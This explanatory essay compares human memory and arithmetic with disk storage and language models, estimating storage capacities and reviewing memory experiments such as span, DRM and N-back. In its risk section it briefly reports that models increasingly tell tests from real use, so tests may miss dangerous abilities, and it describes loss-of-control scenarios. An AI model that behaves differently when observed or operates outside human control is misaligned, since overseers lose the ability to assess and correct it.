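# Human and machine memory and arithmetic, and what they mean for AI risk

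## Background: the kinds of memory and calculation being compared

Memory is the ability to retain some past experience so that it shapes later behaviour. Arithmetic is calculation with numbers by fixed rules. Machines surpassed people at both decades ago, yet hardly anyone thinks a pocket calculator or an ordinary disk is dangerous. The calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than almost anyone, and the disk returns a letter unchanged after ten years.

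Many people think artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous, or likely to become so, even though it runs on the same sort of hardware as conventional computers. More storage and faster arithmetic might add to the danger of a system that can also reason, plan and act, but they seem a poor explanation on their own, since disks and calculators already have them. Examining this question requires care with two terms. "Memory" covers several human capacities that can fail separately. "Machine" covers both the conventional computer, which stores and calculates exactly, and the language model, a program that runs on such a computer, produces text, and often stores and calculates inexactly.

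### Human memory

Psychologists commonly divide human memory into several systems. One is working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at one moment. It lasts for seconds. When a woman reads her dentist's number, 555-0142, off a card and dials it, she holds the digits in working memory until she enters them. If someone asks her a question before she dials, she will probably have to look at the card again.

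Someone who has called the same number for a year can recite it without knowing which call fixed it in her memory. This is semantic memory, the memory of facts without the memory of learning them. She may also remember the afternoon when a receptionist wrote the number on a card for her. This is episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own past. And her thumb may press the right keys even when she stumbles over the digits aloud. This is procedural memory, the memory of skills. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* uses the distinction between skills and stated facts to explain why people can tie a shoe easily but find it hard to give instructions for tying one.

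The line between episodic and semantic memory is harder to draw than these examples suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) describes someone who visited a famous tower as a child but remembers the visit only because his parents told him about it later. The visit is part of his own past, but he remembers it semantically, as he might remember a colleague's trip. The psychologist Endel Tulving, who introduced the distinction, at first defined episodic memory by its content: what happened, where and when. He later defined it mainly by the feeling of reliving the event. Some researchers who study animals have kept the earlier definition because they can't observe what an animal feels. The same difficulty arises with AI agents, meaning AI systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. For an agent, "episodic memory" is best taken to mean a usable record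 of its own past actions, which leaves open whether any feeling accompanies the record.

Memory is usually described in three stages: encoding (taking information in), storage and retrieval. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who brought experimental method to the subject in 1885, described experiences as "inscribed" in the mind and later "read off", as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts. Research on episodic memory has largely moved away from this picture of a written record, though it is still common in everyday speech. In *Key Features of Human Episodic Recollection*, Kelemen and Fenton (2013) use the example of people who mistakenly recalled seeing a school bus in a film, because someone mentioned a bus afterwards, to show that retrieval modifies what it retrieves. According to *Role of sparse episodic information in the progressive construction of event time*, recall combines details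 of the original event with general knowledge drawn from similar events, so a person who remembers rain on the window at a dentist appointment may be remembering the rain from another visit.

Human recall starts from a cue, such as a smell, a name or the first three digits of a number, and the brain reconstructs the rest. Some forgetting happens because the right cue is missing, even though the information is still stored. This doesn't make human memory generally bad. *Why might animals remember?*, a review of research on episodic memory, warns that "reconstruction and unreliability are not the same thing". Experimenters can reliably induce false memories in a laboratory, but that doesn't show how often ordinary recall goes wrong.

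### Storage and calculation in a conventional computer

A computer, by contrast, saves the dentist's number to a disk by turning each character into a fixed pattern of eight bits (the digit 5 becomes 00110101), writing the patterns to a free place on the disk, and entering the address of that place in a table next to the file's name. To read the number back, a program looks up the name, goes to the address and copies the bits. Reading does not change the stored bits, so the ten-thousandth copy matches the first.

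Computer file lookup is rigid because it depends on an exact name. If a program asks for "dentits.txt" instead of "dentist.txt", it gets an error saying that no such file exists, whereas a person would easily cope with so small a slip in the cue. (Search software tolerates misspellings, but only because a programmer built that in.) Disks also wear out, but they carry extra check bits that expose most such faults, so the result is usually an error message. They rarely return a plausible wrong number, which is the typical failure of human memory.

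Computers can do exact calculation, which is arithmetic that gets every digit right by a procedure that works for numbers of any length. To add 384 and 567 on paper, a person works from the right. 4 and 7 make 11, so they write 1 and carry 1; 8, 6 and the carried 1 make 15, so they write 5 and carry 1; 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9, which gives 951. A processor's circuits follow an equivalent procedure in binary, and software can extend it to whole numbers as long as the computer's memory can hold. People can follow such procedures in their heads too, but they have to rely on working memory. Someone who multiplies 47 by 86 mentally has to remember 3,760 (47 × 80) while working out 282 (47 × 6), and can easily forget the first figure. Working on paper removes most of that strain.

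### The language model and where it keeps things

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It consists of many layers of simple units, joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that such networks instead learn to do tasks from data. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a short run of digits). An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the developers end this stage and usually train the network further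 to answer questions and follow requests. In use, the model calculates the probabilities, the software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

One place a model can keep a phone number is parametric memory, which is whatever the parameters hold after training. If thousands of web pages repeat an airline's customer line, training makes those digits very probable after the airline's name. A dentist's number that appeared on one page may leave almost no trace, and a user who asks for it can receive seven digits in the right format that belong to somebody else. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Brain*, trace this kind of error to the form of storage, because the parameters hold knowledge as probability distributions rather than precise records. An engineer also cannot look the number up in one place. According to Salehjahromi, Zadegan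 and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, some layers behave a little like a table of keys and values, but the network combines and refines their outputs across many layers. Researchers can edit a single factual association, but they cannot yet delete one without disturbing related knowledge. The parameters also normally stay fixed in use, so a model that has learned the dentist's number keeps giving it after the dentist has changed it.

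A user can avoid all this by typing the number into the conversation. This puts it in the context window, the text a language model can read at one time while it produces an answer. A mechanism called attention gives more weight to the relevant parts of that text, which makes it easy for the network to copy seven digits from a few lines above. Liang and colleagues note that some windows had grown to millions of tokens by late 2025, though long texts take a lot of computation and models tend to make less use of the middle of them. Each run of the model is independent of the last, and an assistant appears to remember what a user told it ten minutes ago only because the surrounding software feeds in the relevant conversation again each time. When the conversation is closed, the number is lost unless something else saved it.

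External memory consists of files, databases or notes outside the model that it can read from and write to. It stores digits exactly, on a disk. When a user asks for their dentist's number next month, a search program finds the record and pastes it into the context window, and the model copies the number from there. The answer may still be wrong if the software saved a poor summary or the search fetches the previous dentist's number. But people can read, correct and delete these records, which Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, consider the main advantage over storage in parameters.

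Researchers pair each of these with a human counterpart. Liang and colleagues call the context window the model's working memory. Both hold the information currently in use, but their sizes are not comparable, and the shared function doesn't show whether they work the same way. Han and colleagues attach a warning to every such comparison in their survey, noting for example that the "episodes" an agent retrieves are engineered records, not recollections. Salehjahromi and colleagues go further and argue that language models have no lived episodic memory.

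### Why an exact computer can run an inexact calculator

A language model runs on processors that add and multiply very reliably, but this doesn't mean the model can add. When a user types "384 + 567 =", the processor multiplies and adds millions or billions of parameters and intermediate values to calculate which token is likely to come next. In the ordinary running of the model, the processor never adds 384 and 567 directly. Similarly, a computer can carry out every step of a weather simulation as designed and still produce a wrong forecast.

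The model therefore predicts the digits of the answer as text. It may have learned the answer to this particular sum, a method that works for sums in general, or some rough mixture of the two, and models working without tools do make mistakes. The school method runs from right to left because each carry affects the column to its left. A model ordinarily writes its answer from left to right, which adds a difficulty because it must commit to the leading digits first.

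Developers can get around a model's arithmetic errors by connecting it to a calculator or letting it run code. The model produces a request such as "add 384 and 567", ordinary software does the sum, and the result is added to the context window for the model to copy. The whole system then calculates exactly, provided that the model sets up the right sum and copies the answer correctly. Whether "AI can do arithmetic" therefore depends a good deal on whether one means the model alone or the model with its tools.

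### Retrieval, reasoning and understanding

Most adults know that seven times eight is 56 without working it out. This is retrieval, which means producing information that a brain, a model or a database stored earlier. Hardly anyone has memorized 47 × 86, so getting to 4,042 takes reasoning, the process of deriving an answer that wasn't stored by combining information in steps. Each step relies on retrieval, for example of the multiplication tables or the rule for carrying, so a better memory can improve reasoning. Memory can also be mistaken for reasoning, because the written answer "4,042" looks the same whether someone worked it out or had seen it before.

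Students can pass a test by remembering the answers, a minor problem that teachers handle by changing the questions. The problem is bigger with language models, because their training text contains vast numbers of questions with their answers. A model that passes a published examination may have learned a rule that covers new cases, or it may have relied on memorization, the storing of particular training examples. Its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer, gives an observer some help in telling which. The steps help the model more, because they stay in its context window, where it can use them roughly as a person uses working on paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that systems built to generate such steps improved most noticeably in mathematics, coding and science.

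"Understanding" is a disputed word, and much of the dispute comes from confusing two senses of it. One is flexible competence. Someone who understands multiplication sees at a glance that 47 × 86 cannot be 404,200, knows how many tiles a floor of 47 by 86 needs, and can answer when the question is put in an unfamiliar form. Tests can measure this competence, and they tend to find it uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because the same system can excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. The other sense is a conscious grasp of meaning, for which there is no agreed test. A system might be very competent without being conscious. For most questions about danger, competence is what matters, since fraud harms its victim whether or not the program that wrote the letter was conscious.

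### The risks in question

The AI risks related to what a system can remember, calculate or work out include misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse means that a person sets out to do harm and an AI system helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists examples including malicious code and detailed information about pathogens and laboratory methods. Stored knowledge alone might matter here if a model can produce instructions that the person could not otherwise have found or followed.

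An AI system can cause an accident without anyone intending harm, when it invents a fact, writes faulty code or gives misleading advice and somebody relies on it. The harm can range from a minute wasted on a made-up phone number to a death from a made-up drug dose. The danger is greater with agents, because an agent may act on its own error before anyone can step in.

Loss of control refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, including autonomous operation. It also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. The report separately covers systemic risks,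 such as lost jobs and weakened critical thinking, which come from the widespread use of AI across a society. Loss of control is the case furthest from the pocket calculator because it supposes a system that pursues a course of action over time and against resistance. Such a system would need a working record of what it had done and what remained to do.

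## Estimates of how much people and machines can store, and how fast they work

Researchers measure both storage and speed in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, so picking one of eight equally likely options takes 3 bits, and a random decimal digit takes about 3.3. Eight bits make a byte, and a billion bytes make a gigabyte. Manufacturers print a disk's capacity on its label, but the capacity of human memory has to be estimated, and estimates run from about 10⁹ bits (1 followed by nine zeros) to 10²⁰. The highest estimate is a hundred billion times the lowest, mostly because researchers counted different things.

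### Counting the parts of the brain

A synapse is a junction where one neuron (nerve cell) passes signals to another. On the standard view in neuroscience, learning strengthens or weakens synapses, and these strengths hold memories somewhat as a neural network's parameters hold what it has learned. One can therefore estimate the brain's capacity by multiplying the number of synapses by the number of bits each can hold. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each, which gives 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. They put this at roughly 50 terabytes, or 50,000 gigabytes.

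Measurements in rats suggest that a synapse can store close to 5 bits. According to the trade magazine Research & Development World, a team reconstructed a piece of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, and found places where two synapses joined the same pair of neurons. The sizes of these synapses differed by as little as 8 percent. The team concluded that synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, and specifying one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits. The measurements come from one region of the rat brain, so it is far from certain that the figure applies to every synapse in a human brain.

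The number of synapses is also uncertain. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, uses ranges of 30 to 138 billion neurons and 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron, because published estimates vary that much. The highest combination gives 138 times as many synapses as the lowest. Nowinski's own results, which run to petabytes (millions of gigabytes), are estimates of the disk space a computer would need to store a map of the brain's wiring, not of how much the brain can remember. The simplest full version of that map uses 14 bytes per synapse just to record what it connects.

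Even an exact count of synapses might not show how much the brain can store. Zheng and Meister call 50 terabytes a vast overestimate because it treats every possible combination of synapse strengths as a working brain. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle had already objected, in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), that the brain is highly redundant and that the existence of so many synapses doesn't show that they all contribute to memory. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) lists evidence that lasting memories may not be stored in synapses at all. The hippocampus replaces most of its dendritic spines (small bumps that carry synapses) every two weeks, though memories can last for decades. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it after metamorphosis, which dismantles the relevant synapses. Cook proposes that neurons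 instead store memories through the activity of their genes. This is speculative, and most neuroscientists still favor synapses, but if he is even partly right, counting synapses is the wrong way to measure memory.

Older estimates were even rougher. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) cited estimates of the brain's capacity from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits and leaned toward the low end, but gave no derivation. He guessed that most of this storage held visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to do well in his imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits.

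The largest figure, 10²⁰ bits, comes from a 1958 book by the mathematician John von Neumann. Merkle describes it as an estimate of all the nerve impulses in a brain over a lifetime, and thinks it is almost certainly too high. It would be the size of a person's memory only if the brain recorded every impulse.

### Measuring what people retain

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information an adult retains. He based his estimates on measured rates of learning and forgetting, and on how much information people need for tasks that rely on memory, rather than on the brain's hardware. His methods gave answers around 10⁹ bits, or about an eighth of a gigabyte.

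Merkle explains that Landauer derived the learning rates by reviewing experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music and nonsense syllables, and took a test minutes to days later. The tests were often multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would show up. In many experiments, people who had never seen or heard the material took the same test, which showed how much an intelligent person could guess.

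Suppose, for example, that each question has four options, the comparison group does no better than chance, and people who studied each item for one second always choose correctly. They have retained 2 bits per item, or 2 bits per second. Merkle reports that the rates in the real experiments were very close to this for visual, verbal and musical material. At this rate, a person would retain somewhat more than 10⁹ bits over a lifetime.

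Merkle considers the result accurate only to within a factor of ten. It also omits skills such as riding a bicycle, which the experiments did not test. More importantly, the experiments measured how fast people add to memory and did not look for a point at which memory fills up. Landauer's figure therefore estimates how much people have stored, while the synapse count estimates how much they could store. That difference probably accounts for much of the gap between 10⁹ and 5 × 10¹⁴. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because they have so much more hardware than stored information.

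### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister base their own low estimate on the speed of human behavior, counting how many distinguishable things a person could have done in a given time. A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit on average (a reader who sees "predictabl" hardly needs the last letter), so the typist works at 10 bits per second. How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't count, because the text comes out the same.

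Competitions that involve no typing give similar values. A record holder in blindfolded Rubik's cube solving studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits per second. A champion who memorized the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 18 bits per second. The record for memorizing binary digits, 1,467 in five minutes, is equivalent to about 5 bits per second.

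The figure of ten bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's full list runs from about 5 bits per second in simple reaction tests to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. Some of the variation comes from the choice of unit. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites about 39 bits per second for speech counted by its sounds, and about 13 for language counted by its words. Other laboratory limits are lower. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts the limit on cognitive control, roughly the selection of what to process, at 3 to 4 bits per second. The experiment varied how unpredictable the stimuli were and how long people saw them.

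The senses take in far more than the roughly 10 bits per second estimated for human behavior. Each cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so an eye's 6 million or so cones can together transmit about 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to 10⁹ and divide it by 10 to get a ratio of 100 million, which they suggest may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. Some of the reduction happens before the signal leaves the eye, since the optic nerve carries at most about 10⁸ bits per second.

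The two rates also count different things. The sensory figure includes every change in light that a cone can signal, while the behavioral figure includes only differences that affect the result of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) uses the Rubik's cube as an example. Turning one face requires finger placement, muscle coordination and constant correction by touch, but only the choice of which face to turn is counted. On this reading, 10 bits per second is the rate at which people update their high-level choices. Jiang leaves open whether people also have a faster inner stream of plans that never reaches behavior.

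Many people find the figure of 10 bits per second hard to accept, and Zheng and Meister answer three objections. One is that some people have photographic memory. They reply that anyone who had it would win every memory contest, and the actual winners memorize at about 10 bits per second. The best contrary evidence is a 1970 report of one person who could combine two patterns of 10,000 random dots seen on different days, which would require close to 100 bits per second. No later report has supported it. They also consider an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have learned about 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits per second.

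Vision is sharp only within a few degrees of the center of gaze, which is a reply to another objection, that a single glance seems to take in a scene full of detail. The rest of the scene seems sharp because people can look at any part of it whenever they want. Zheng and Meister suggest testing this by asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table.

The objection from unconscious learning is harder to dismiss. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens had learned only that lines fall within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which is log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This shows that a visible change in the brain can carry very little information, but not that everything people learn unconsciously, such as how to balance on a bicycle, carries so little. Zheng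 and Meister concede that unconscious learning might bypass the limit, though they know of no convincing account of how.

If the limit holds, it caps what a person can learn in a lifetime. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for a century (about 3.15 × 10⁹ seconds), without sleeping or forgetting anything, would collect about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister add at most 0.8 gigabytes for what the genome contributes to the brain, and the total still fits on a thumb drive. At the higher rate of 39 bits per second for speech, the lifetime total would be about 15 gigabytes. Both totals are less than a thousandth of 50 terabytes.

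### How much a language model's parameters hold

A language model's answers alone don't show how much it has stored, because it may have worked out a correct answer instead of memorizing it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random tokens. These tokens follow no rule that a model could learn, so it can predict them only by memorizing them.

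Morris and colleagues measured memorization by compression. Suppose there are 1,024 possible tokens. Without the model, recording one random token takes 10 bits. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, a compression program using its predictions needs only 1 bit, so the parameters must supply the other 9. The researchers added up these savings over a whole dataset. They repeated the process with larger and larger datasets until the total stopped rising, and took the plateau as the model's capacity.

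The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure was fairly stable across model sizes, and using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Most of the bits in a parameter therefore hold no recoverable data. When trained on ordinary text, the models memorized particular passages until their capacity was full, then began to learn patterns they could reuse.

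Song and Ye (2026) adapted this method to small two-layer models in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* and found a capacity of only about 0.785 bits per parameter. They trained the models to attach random labels to inputs and counted only the information in the labels. One of their training sets has 6,328 examples with labels of about 6.8 bits each, or roughly 43,000 bits in total. A model needs about 55,000 parameters to memorize it at 0.785 bits per parameter, but would need only 12,000 at 3.6 bits.

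Part of the difference probably comes from the counting rule. A model must use some of its parameters to tell the inputs apart, which Song and Ye's measure doesn't count, whereas Morris and colleagues counted every token in a sequence. The models and the training also differed, so there may be other causes. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found yet another value for factual knowledge, about 2 bits per parameter, so a parameter's capacity evidently depends on what is being stored.

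Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, so it cannot have kept most of that text word for word. By coincidence, this capacity is close to Zheng and Meister's limit for how much a person could learn in a century.

Mistral Large 4, an open model from October 2026 (anyone can download its parameters), reportedly has 1.05 trillion parameters. At the same rate, it could store about 3.8 × 10¹² bits, or 470 gigabytes. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the study by Morris and colleagues, whose largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. The capacities they list individually come from models with at most 6.9 million. At 2 bits per parameter, the total would be about 260 gigabytes, and at Song and Ye's rate, about 100 gigabytes.

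| What the estimate counts | Bits | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| What an adult retains (Landauer) | 10⁹ | 0.1 |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, eleventh edition (Turing) | 2 × 10⁹ | 0.25 |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, at 3.6 bits each | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3.6 |
| Intake at 10 bits per second for 100 years (Zheng and Meister) | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 4 |
| Model with 1.05 trillion parameters, at 3.6 bits each | 3.8 × 10¹² | 470 |
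| All human synapses, at 5 bits each (Zheng and Meister) | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 50,000 |
| All nerve impulses in a lifetime (von Neumann, from Merkle) | 10²⁰ | 12 billion |

The largest model can hold more than a person by some of these estimates and less by others. Its capacity is more than a hundred times what a century of human intake would fill, but less than one percent of the synapse figure. The low human estimates make the fairer comparison because they count information that people can show they have, as the model estimates do. The methods still differ, since researchers filled the models with random data until they could store no more, and nobody has tested a person's memory that way. Any proposal to cap an AI system's storage at the human level would first have to settle on one of these figures, and an ordinary laptop disk can hold 470 gigabytes.

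### How fast processors, models and people add

A conventional processor core running at 3 billion cycles per second can complete at least one addition per cycle, or at least 3 billion per second. A person who adds 384 and 567 has to take in six digits, or about 20 bits. At Zheng and Meister's rate, that takes 2 seconds, even if the adding itself takes no time. The processor is about 6 billion times faster. Some people who train for years on the abacus or in mental arithmetic are much quicker, but even if they were a hundred times quicker, the processor would still be about 60 million times faster.

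A language model adding without tools gets little of this advantage. An ordinary network with 8 billion parameters uses nearly all of them for each token, which takes about 8 billion multiplications and as many additions. A single core doing one operation at a time would need about 5 seconds to produce one token of the answer, longer than the person needs to read the question. Models respond quickly in practice because they run on chips that perform many operations at once.

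The brain is fast by some measures. *Artificial Stupidity* reports an estimate that replicating all of a person's functions would take about 10¹⁴ computer instructions per second, scaled up from the computing needed to find edges in images. It also reports an upper limit of about 10¹⁷ operations per second, based on the number of synapses. These figures depend heavily on what counts as an operation, but they suggest that people add slowly for some reason other than too little brain activity.

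Zheng and Meister point to the difference between parallel and serial work. The eye and the visual cortex process many parts of an image at once, whereas people seem to think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister discuss the idea that this limit goes back to early animals, whose nervous systems guided them toward food and had to choose only one path at a time. This is plausible, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't explain what in the brain causes the limit today.

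Speed can be a large advantage to a system that can already do a task. When programs play people at the strategy game StarCraft, the organizers limit the programs to a rate of action that a person could sustain. Zheng and Meister also predict that machines will excel at every human task simply because their computing power doubles every two years. This is a weak reason, because although faster hardware makes it cheaper to train and run a large network, a calculator that runs a thousand times faster can still only do arithmetic.

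Turing noted in 1950 that the parts of a machine comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he thought they probably didn't need to be any faster. He also expected engineers to provide enough storage. He thought the main problem was writing the program. He estimated that sixty people could write it in fifty years if they discarded none of their work, and he hoped for a quicker method, such as building a simple machine that could learn and then teaching it.

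### What the number of bits leaves out

A bit count measures the amount of information, regardless of what the information means. Morris and colleagues filled their models to capacity with meaningless tokens, and a model full of medical knowledge might hold no more bits. A list of random phone numbers can contain as much information as instructions for making a poison, or more, because random digits are harder to compress than sentences.

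The count also does not show whether people can recall the information when they need it. Many of the tests Landauer analyzed offered several answers to choose from, and a person who recognizes the right answer may be unable to produce it without help.

Capacity alone does not determine how a system uses its storage. Song and Ye trained small models on half of all the problems in a simple form of division and tested them on the other half. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorize every training answer but still learned the general rule, and they solved the unseen problems as soon as they had mastered the training problems. Larger models memorized the answers first and learned the rule later. Song and Ye argue that a model tends toward whichever it can learn faster, the answers or the rule, and that larger models memorize faster.

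## Experiments on memory in people and language models

Psychologists measure memory by giving people something to learn and counting how much they can later produce or recognize. Researchers now give language models the same tests, usually by placing the material in the context window and asking about it there. The scores are easy to compare, but the model still has the original text available, like a person taking a memory test with the page open. Even so, models make mistakes, and some look surprisingly similar to human ones.

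### How many items people and models can hold

George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) popularized the observation that most adults can repeat back about seven digits, letters or words after hearing them once. Miller counted in chunks, meaning units that a person already knows. The digits 1, 9, 4, 5 are four chunks to a small child but one chunk to an adult who recognizes the year 1945. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan argued that seven is too high because people in ordinary tests group the items or rehearse them silently. When experimenters prevent this, people hold about four chunks.

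*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compares 50 people with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks. The people saw digits one at a time and could repeat 6.88 of them on average. Every model correctly repeated sequences of up to twenty digits. Other tasks included retelling a short story, repeating digits in reverse, and memorizing a map and then describing routes across it. The models scored close to the maximum on all ten tasks.

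Earlier tests on smaller models found that a model can repeat digits that it cannot reliably reorder. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models and found that all of them could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, but the smaller ones began to fail at 15 to 20 digits when they had to reverse the order. People also find reversal harder, with an average span of about five digits instead of seven. In a card-sorting game where the player has to work out the current rule from feedback and the rule changes without notice, the models sorted 27 to 44 percent of the cards correctly, compared with 70 to 80 percent for people. The researchers did not let the models write out intermediate steps, so these results probably understate what the models could do.

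### Pictures, and words that were never on the list

A memory span of four or seven items is a poor measure of how much people retain. In *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973), Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures for five seconds each over several days. He then showed them pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and asked which they had seen before. They chose correctly 83 percent of the time. Someone who remembered 66 percent of the pictures and guessed on the rest would get the same score, so the result corresponds to about 6,600 remembered pictures.

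A vague impression of each picture might have been enough in that test, because the pictures differed so much. Timothy Brady and colleagues made the choice harder in *Visual Long-Term Memory Has a Massive Storage Capacity for Object Details* (2008). People saw 2,500 objects for three seconds each and then had to pick the object they had seen from each of a series of pairs. They were right 92 percent of the time when the other object was of a different kind, 88 percent when it was another example of the same kind, and 87 percent when it was the same object in a different state or position. These were tests of recognition, though, and nobody could have listed all the objects.

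The Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task is a common way to induce false memories in the laboratory. An experimenter presents related words, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", but leaves out the word that links them, "sleep". In *Creating False Memories* (1995), Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott found that people recalled the missing word for 55 percent of 15-word lists. On a later recognition test, people said they had heard the missing word about as often as they recognized words that were on the lists.

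Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a version of this test in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*. The model read 120 words from eight lists, then judged words one at a time as old or new. It recognized every word it had read, even after a few math problems. It also accepted 11.4 percent of the missing theme words, compared with 5.3 percent of other new words. This effect is in the same direction as the human one but far smaller, and the eight lists have only eight theme words, though Cao and colleagues consider the result highly consistent with the human effect. Two smaller open models showed no false memory, rejecting every theme word.

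The evidence for human-like errors is stronger when many facts share the same parts. Someone who has learned three facts, that the lawyer is in the park, in the bank and in the church, takes longer to confirm any of them than someone who has learned only one fact about the lawyer. Psychologists call this the fan effect. Cao and colleagues gave 32 facts like these to GPT-4.1. Its accuracy fell from 99.1 percent when each person and place appeared once to 91.5 percent when each appeared twice.

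They then paired made-up objects with made-up locations and let each appear in up to 20 facts. The model still recognized almost all of the true pairs (97.0 percent when each item appeared once and 98.8 percent when it appeared 20 times), but the rate at which it accepted false pairs made from familiar parts rose from 16.9 to 52.5 percent. It also accepted false pairs more often as the test went on, though Cao and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of a question's position from that of the growing text.

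Other results from this study are less human-like. People freely recalling a list remember the beginning and end better than the middle, while GPT-4.1 perfectly recognized words from every position in a 12-word list. The model did worse as the list of facts grew longer, which Cao and colleagues count as a similarity because people recall less from longer lists. But they tested the model on recognition, and they note that the human effect in recognition is small or absent when experimenters control for delay and attention.

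### How memory athletes work around the limit

The best human performances depend on avoiding this sort of confusion. In the competition event Speed Cards, people memorize the order of a shuffled deck as quickly as they can. *Representational Tenets for Memory Athletics* (Schmidt, Larue and colleagues, 2023) describes how competitors do it, based mainly on the experience of co-author Nelson Dellis, whose best time is 40.65 seconds.

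Dellis does most of the work before the competition, by learning a person, an action and an object for each of the 52 cards. The five of clubs, for example, might be Eric Clapton, playing an instrument, and a guitar. To memorize a deck, he takes three cards at a time and combines the person from the first, the action from the second and the object from the third into one scene. He then imagines the scene at the next stop on a familiar route through his old high school. Seventeen scenes cover all but one card. To recall the deck, he walks the route in his mind and translates each scene back into cards.

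Dellis also chooses images that are hard to mix up. Kobe Bryant and Shaquille O'Neal are both in his system and could both be shooting a basketball, so he has one dribble and the other dunk. His images have become less detailed with practice. For the ace of spades, he no longer sees Arnold Schwarzenegger and only hears his voice.

The technique relies on long-term memory for the codes and the route. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the athletes' working memory is no larger than anyone else's, and compare Dellis with a waiter who could remember many orders but always divided his customers into groups of at most four. Their account is plausible and fits Cowan's limit, but it rests largely on one competitor's description of his own mind, and much of the proposed brain mechanism is still a hypothesis. A language model can repeat 52 cards without this preparation because it can copy them from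 its context window.

### The dispute over the N-back task

If a model can copy whatever it needs, it shouldn't have a human-like limit on working memory. The N-back task seemed to show that models have one anyway. In this task, the participant sees a series of letters and says for each one whether it matches the letter N places earlier. In a 2-back test with the letters r, t, k, t, the last t is a match. If the series is r, t, k, r, the last r is a lure, because it repeats a letter from three places back. A person who answers "match" has remembered the r but not where it was. Human performance usually drops sharply at 3-back.

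Researchers score the task with a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"). It combines the hit rate H, the share of true matches the person reports, with the false-alarm rate F, the share of non-matches they wrongly report as matches:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms, z(H) is about 1 and z(F) about −1, so d′ is about 2. Someone who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of 0, however often they answer "match". When matches are rare, someone who nearly always answers "no match" can still have high plain accuracy, so d′ is a fairer measure.

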